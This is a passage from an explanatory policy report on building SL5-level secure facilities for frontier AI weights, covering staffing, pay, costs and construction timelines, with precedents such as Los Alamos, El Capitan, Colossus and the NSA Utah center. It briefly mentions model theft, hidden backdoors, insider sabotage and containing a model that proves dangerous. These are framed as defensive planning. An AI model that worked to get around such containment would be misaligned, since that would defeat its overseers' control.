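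A smaller group also helps the defender. The developer can investigate each of 100 people for longer, monitor them more closely, and require several approvals for any large experiment. On balance, automation probably makes the weights safer from theft, but only strict limits on what one researcher can order would give similar protection against sabotage.

Automation does less to reduce the number of operators, since someone still has to replace broken parts. Operators can be as dangerous as researchers. Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013, was a contractor with a Top Secret clearance who had administered the agency's computer systems. Afterward, the agency began requiring two people to approve decisions about sensitive data, according to AI Frontiers.

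### Pay, location and life without a phone

An AI researcher who joined the civil service would take a large pay cut. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's employees cost the company more than $100,000 each per month. That is at least $1.2 million a year, about six times the top of the main federal pay scale. Researchers would therefore almost certainly have to remain employees of the developer or a contractor.

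A developer could afford to pay researchers extra for the inconvenience. Spending 50% more on 1,000 researchers would add about $600 million a year, while the chips in the high case lose about $4.8 billion in value a year. But extra pay may not sway researchers who already own valuable stock.

The Manhattan Project is the usual evidence that scientists will accept isolation. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not work on the physics. At Los Alamos, scientists and their families lived in government housing behind fences, and officials monitored their communications. The scientists accepted these conditions during a world war, when no private company was offering them the same work. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup" instead.

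Today's weapons laboratories are a better comparison. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have employed roughly 40,000 people in recent years, in peacetime, and many of them leave their phones outside and work on closed networks. Livermore is about an hour's drive from San Francisco, so this kind of work does not require an isolated site. But the laboratories' scientists chose a career in which secrecy is normal, and nuclear weapons designers have few other places to work.

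Many AI researchers are used to publishing, traveling to conferences and changing jobs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that asking them about their finances, sex lives and drug use, and requiring advance approval for foreign travel, would probably severely harm recruitment and slow research.

The SL5 draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the closed network over encrypted links, if the links prove secure enough. Most researchers would then not have to move, because only the operators would need to live near the data center. Researchers would still work all day in a windowless office without a phone or the open internet, although the developer could keep copies of papers and software on the closed network.

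It is uncertain how many would accept this, but they would have a strong professional reason to if the best model ran nowhere else. The OpenAI researchers who apparently moved work away from Astra might have stayed with it if the other models had been much weaker.

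## How long each route would take

A developer can order chips, arrange power, put up a building and vet staff at the same time, so the opening date depends mostly on whichever of these takes longest. Moving a small fleet into an already accredited facility would probably take 7 to 20 months. Hardening a private campus now under construction would take about 18 to 36 months, and building a new secured site about three to seven years.

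### Which steps can overlap

The total time for each route is roughly

T = A + max(power, building, chips, staff) + C

where A is the time to reach an agreement and design the security, and C is the time to install, test and approve the equipment. The design has to come first because it determines which walls need shielding and which cables need filters, and because an accrediting official reviews the plans before work starts. Testing and approval come last, since nobody can test a shielded room until its walls are closed. Only after approval can the developer bring in the weights.

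| Months for each step | Accredited capacity | Private campus under construction | New secured site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and security design | 1–3 | 3–6 | 9–15 |
| Power | Already there | 9–18 | 24–60 |
| Building | Already there | 9–18 | 24–36 |
| Chips | 3–8 | 3–8 | 3–8 |
| Vetting staff | Up to 8 | About 8 | About 8 |
| Installation, testing and approval | 3–9 | 6–12 | 6–12 |
| **Total** | **7–20** | **18–36** | **39–87** |
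| Opening date if work starts in January 2027 | August 2027 to September 2028 | July 2028 to January 2030 | April 2030 to April 2034 |
| Slowest step | Approval | Power and building work | Power |
| Likely size | 2 to 10 MW, perhaps a few tens | 100 to 600 MW | 100 MW to 1 GW |

The ranges are rough because few comparable projects have public dates. They assume the buyer gets priority for chips or diverts a delivery it has already ordered.

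None of the three schedules allows time for chip makers to add the features that SL5 needs. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, protecting the weights still depends partly on the server's main processor. Commercial chip makers also do not promise protection against physical attacks.

### Moving into accredited capacity

The fastest precedent is OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos. The laboratory announced the partnership on January 30, 2025 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), and o3 was running on Venado's classified network by August 28, about seven months later. But Venado had opened in April 2024, and the laboratory had always planned to move the machine to the secure network, as it explained in *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Seven months is therefore a fair minimum for a developer with a suitable machine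 already in place.

El Capitan is a better guide for new machines. LeGendre and Bertsch (2025) report in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* that the first computing units arrived at Livermore in March 2024 and the last in May. The laboratory accepted the finished system in October and moved it to the classified environment in March 2025, ten months after the last delivery. Before the move, scientists used it for unclassified work. A developer could similarly run older models on a new machine awaiting approval, but not the model the developer wanted to protect.

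Livermore announced the $600 million contract for El Capitan in August 2019 and expected delivery in late 2022, according to *DOE/NNSA, Lab Announce Partnership with Cray to Develop NNSA's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2019). The full process, from contract to classified use, took more than five and a half years. Much of that time is a poor guide for an AI developer, because Livermore ordered the machine years before its AMD processors went on sale, while a developer would buy chips already in mass production.

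Livermore's power upgrade is more relevant. The laboratory broke ground in June 2020 (*Exascale Computing Facility Modernization*, 2020), and NNSA approved completion in May 2022 (NNSA, 2022). In those 23 months, builders installed new transmission lines and substations to raise the computing center's electrical capacity from 45 to 85 MW, and more than doubled its cooling capacity. The power was ready 22 months before the first computing units arrived.

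El Capitan draws about 30 MW, which leaves up to 55 MW for cooling and other computers. If Livermore could spare half of that, a developer might fit 20 MW of new accelerators there, twice the low case. But the laboratory has other machines to power and will want room to install El Capitan's successor before switching El Capitan off. Companies' classified regions are the other option. Amazon's Secret cloud for industry, which Konkel describes, and CoreWeave's plan with Leidos might suit a developer better, but neither has a published capacity.

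### Hardening a campus under construction

The first Colossus cluster in Memphis is the best-known example of fast construction. NVIDIA reports that xAI built it in 122 days and started training 19 days after the first rack arrived. The cluster began with 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 128 MW including their servers, more than the middle case. Other companies took around 15 months to build similar clusters, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

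xAI saved time by reusing an empty Electrolux factory and by not waiting for the grid. The factory came with only 15 MW of industrial power, according to R&D World. xAI brought in gas turbines, and used batteries to smooth the sudden swings in demand that AI training causes. The site's 150 MW grid substation came online in 2025, months after xAI had switched on the cluster, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reports. An environmental group later photographed 35 turbines operating there, which drew controversy.

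Colossus is a poor comparison for a secured facility because it did not need continuous shielded walls, filtered power or vetted crews. The 122 days also presumably leave out the time xAI spent ordering the chips. In a converted factory, a defender would also have to inspect or tear out the walls. If a developer matched xAI's four months for power and construction, but needed three months for security design and six for installation and approval, the project would still take 13 months. Security design, installation and approval would take nine of those months, so faster construction would save little more.

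Most campuses will be slower than Colossus. Portsmouth's first 800 MW is not due until 2028, though that leaves time to add secure halls to the design. The developer could also harden 100 MW first and open the rest as an ordinary data center. Bisnow reports that Colossus 2 was on course to reach its first 200 MW after six months, which suggests how soon part of a campus can start operating.

The upper end of the range, 600 MW, is based on the first phase at Portsmouth or a similar campus becoming one secured site. Nobody has approved a classified hall close to that size, so the estimate of 6 to 12 months for installation and approval is especially uncertain. A developer that certified its own building might finish sooner.

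### Building a new secured site

The National Security Agency (NSA) built its Utah Data Center from scratch on a National Guard base. An intelligence official discussed the project publicly in October 2009. The Army Corps of Engineers awarded a $1.2 billion construction contract in September 2010 (Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah*, 2010), and construction began in January 2011. The Corps planned to finish in October 2013 (ENR's *Construction of National Cyber Security Center Gets Under Way in Utah*).

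Four years after the announcement, the center was still not open. Project documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal described ten electrical failures in 13 months, which had destroyed hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and delayed the opening by a year. Vermont Public's *NSA Says It Has 'Mitigated' Meltdowns At Utah Data Farm* (2013) reported that backup generators had failed numerous tests and the cooling systems were still untested. The NSA said it had dealt with the failures, but Corps investigators had found no sign that the proposed equipment changes would prevent more.

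The site needed 65 MW. If that includes cooling, the computers could draw about 46 to 54 MW, only half the power in the middle case. The contract also didn't cover computers, storage and secure communications, which an NSA historian estimated would cost nearly $2 billion more.

The NSA had chosen the location because of the power available there. Route Fifty's *$1B NSA 'spy' center underway in Utah* (2011) reports that by 2006 the agency had used up what the local grid could supply at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The agency also started the slow steps early, and says it hired a contractor to plan and build the power and water supply before the Corps awarded the main building contract.

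AI developers now have far more experience with large electrical systems than the NSA's builders had, and some of their sites are more than ten times as large as the NSA's Utah site. But their halls use much more power per square meter. The Utah site had about 5 kilowatts of computing per square meter of computer space, while the area taken up by racks and aisles in the middle case would have about 32. Electrical faults are therefore still a reason to allow time for testing.

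A second NSA project had a similar construction schedule. The agency broke ground on a computing center at Fort Meade in May 2013 and expected to finish in 2016, with about 6,000 workers involved, according to *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013). The agency planned for about three years of construction even though it already used the base, which had guards and roads in place.

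Oak Ridge during the Manhattan Project shows how quickly a government can build in wartime. The Army acquired about 59,000 acres and removed the families living there in the last quarter of 1942 (Atomic Archive's *Clinton Engineer Works (Oak Ridge)*). By mid-1945, the site's transmission system could deliver up to 310 MW, including 200 MW for the Y-12 uranium plant, according to the American Physical Society's *Kilowatts to Kilotons*. The site reached that total capacity, about three times the middle case, in less than three years.

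The Army got this speed by building before the designs were ready. It broke ground on Y-12 in February 1943, and construction soon outpaced the blueprints (Atomic Archive's *Construction of Y-12*). Skilled workers were scarce, and some of the work required special clearances. That autumn, the first units leaked and their welds and circuits failed because nobody had tried the technology in a pilot plant (Atomic Archive's *Shakedown at Y-12*).

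A modern project would be technically easier, since engineers already know how to run data centers, but it would have much less freedom to act. The Army did not need a state regulator's approval or an environmental review, and it could take land from its owners. Starting construction before the drawings were finished would also conflict with the design reviews that SCIFs need. Even if an agency head waived the reviews, a mistake in a shielded wall is hard to fix after the equipment is installed.

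These precedents suggest that a new 100 MW site would take about four years where the grid has spare capacity. A gigawatt site that needs its own power plant would more likely take five to seven years. Berg and Ho cite an Epoch AI estimate of about five years for plants larger than 3 GW, though they expect government backing to shorten that considerably.

### A site that shrinks while its builders work

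Another problem with a new site is that the AI industry keeps growing during construction. Suppose the government decides today to build a 1 GW site and opens it in four years. If annual sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year, the industry will by then be buying about 39 times (2.5⁴) as much per year as it does now.

In 2026, a 1 GW site filled with GB300s would hold 3.4% of the year's new computing. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the same gigawatt will support about 3.8 times as much computing (1.4⁴) in 2030. But annual output will have grown 39-fold, so the site's share will fall about tenfold (39/3.8), to about 0.3%. Keeping the original share would take about 10 GW.

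| Years until opening | Growth in computing sold | Gain at the same power | Fall in the site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 2 | 6.3-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 4 | 39-fold | 3.8-fold | 10-fold |

The trend may not last that long. The chips sold in 2026 would draw about 29 GW at the GB300's power use. Ten times that would be nearly 300 GW of new load in a single year, more than half of average US electricity use. If sales grew 1.8-fold a year instead, the site's share would fall by a factor of 2.7.

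A falling share matters most to a developer whose rivals keep expanding their research. It matters much less to an agency that wants a fixed number of agents for a particular job, because newer chips will let the same site run more of them. Either way, the owner should order the chips last. An owner that stored 2026 chips for four years would miss the efficiency gain, and its share would fall 39-fold instead of tenfold.

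### The developers' dates

OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Thiergart and colleagues also cite a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation. They cited it in March 2026, which would put that step in 2027 or early 2028.

If work began in January 2027, accredited capacity would be the only route likely to be open by then, and it would probably hold a fleet close to the low case. A hardened campus could open between July 2028 and January 2030, roughly in line with the SL5 Task Force's aim to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A new site would miss both dates unless automated research arrives several years later than the developers expect.

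The Task Force's six-month target for switching on SL5 matches the shortest time in the schedules above for installation, testing and approval at a private campus or a new site. To be protected by March 2028, a developer would have to decide to switch on SL5 by September 2027, and the site would already need power, walls, vetted staff and probably chips.

### Whether to prepare early

Nevo argues for starting before anyone knows whether the country will need SL5. He writes that if national security depended on protecting AI systems tomorrow, the United States would be "years away" from being able to protect them. He doubts that companies will prepare on their own, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor, and spending heavily on security puts it at a disadvantage if its competitors do not. Attackers also tend to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders,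 who have to evaluate and approve them first.

The slow steps are also relatively cheap. Livermore's upgrade added 40 MW of electrical capacity for less than $100 million, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan*. At $2.5 million per megawatt, power and cooling for 100 MW would cost about $250 million, roughly an eighth of the price of the chips in the middle case. Shielding, walls and guards would add to that, as would choosing a site without nearby transmission lines. But most of the money would not be wasted, because the owner could use the prepared halls for commercial work until they were needed.

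In *Security*, a talk about the Task Force's work, Thiergart (2025) said the effort was "probably about three years late" but could still succeed. She thought the infrastructure had to be ready in one to two years. Even partial success would make an attack more expensive, and strong containment could give people more time to respond if a model itself turned out to be dangerous. She also suggested rewarding companies that reach higher security levels with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, which would provide some of the benefit in the years before an emergency.

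Sceptics reply that no developer would adopt such isolation. In their view, organizations often ask for the highest security, refuse the measures it requires, and then install something weaker and treat it as equivalent. They think the requirements for a closed network and a trusted supply chain are the most likely to be dropped. Some also doubt that any measures could protect a file in daily use from a top-priority state operation for two years.

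Thiergart's own account partly supports the sceptics. She said that the government's usual way of dividing secrets among small groups would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, that clearances were too slow, and that engineers would not move to the desert. She also said it was an open question whether a developer could keep running models at all at SL5. OpenAI researchers apparently moved their work away from Astra, much as a sceptic would predict.

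But "never" seems too strong. OpenAI was willing to disrupt its own work in 2026, when it paused work and cut training off from the internet after a series of incidents. The theft of a leading model, or a government order, could change what other developers will tolerate. The sceptics' argument is also stronger against a full SL5 site costing tens of billions of dollars than against spare power and a few well-designed halls. As the sceptics warn, a company could still advertise a building as ready for SL5 and never pay for the guards, inspections and restrictions that would make it secure.

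A pilot would help settle the question by showing how much research a team can do under these restrictions. Nevo would start full-scale construction only after successful prototypes. On the fastest schedule, with 7 months for the pilot and then 39 for the new site, the site would still open nearly four years after the decision, and slower schedules would extend well into the 2030s. The government could avoid most of that delay by arranging land and power during the pilot and designing the secure halls once it had results.
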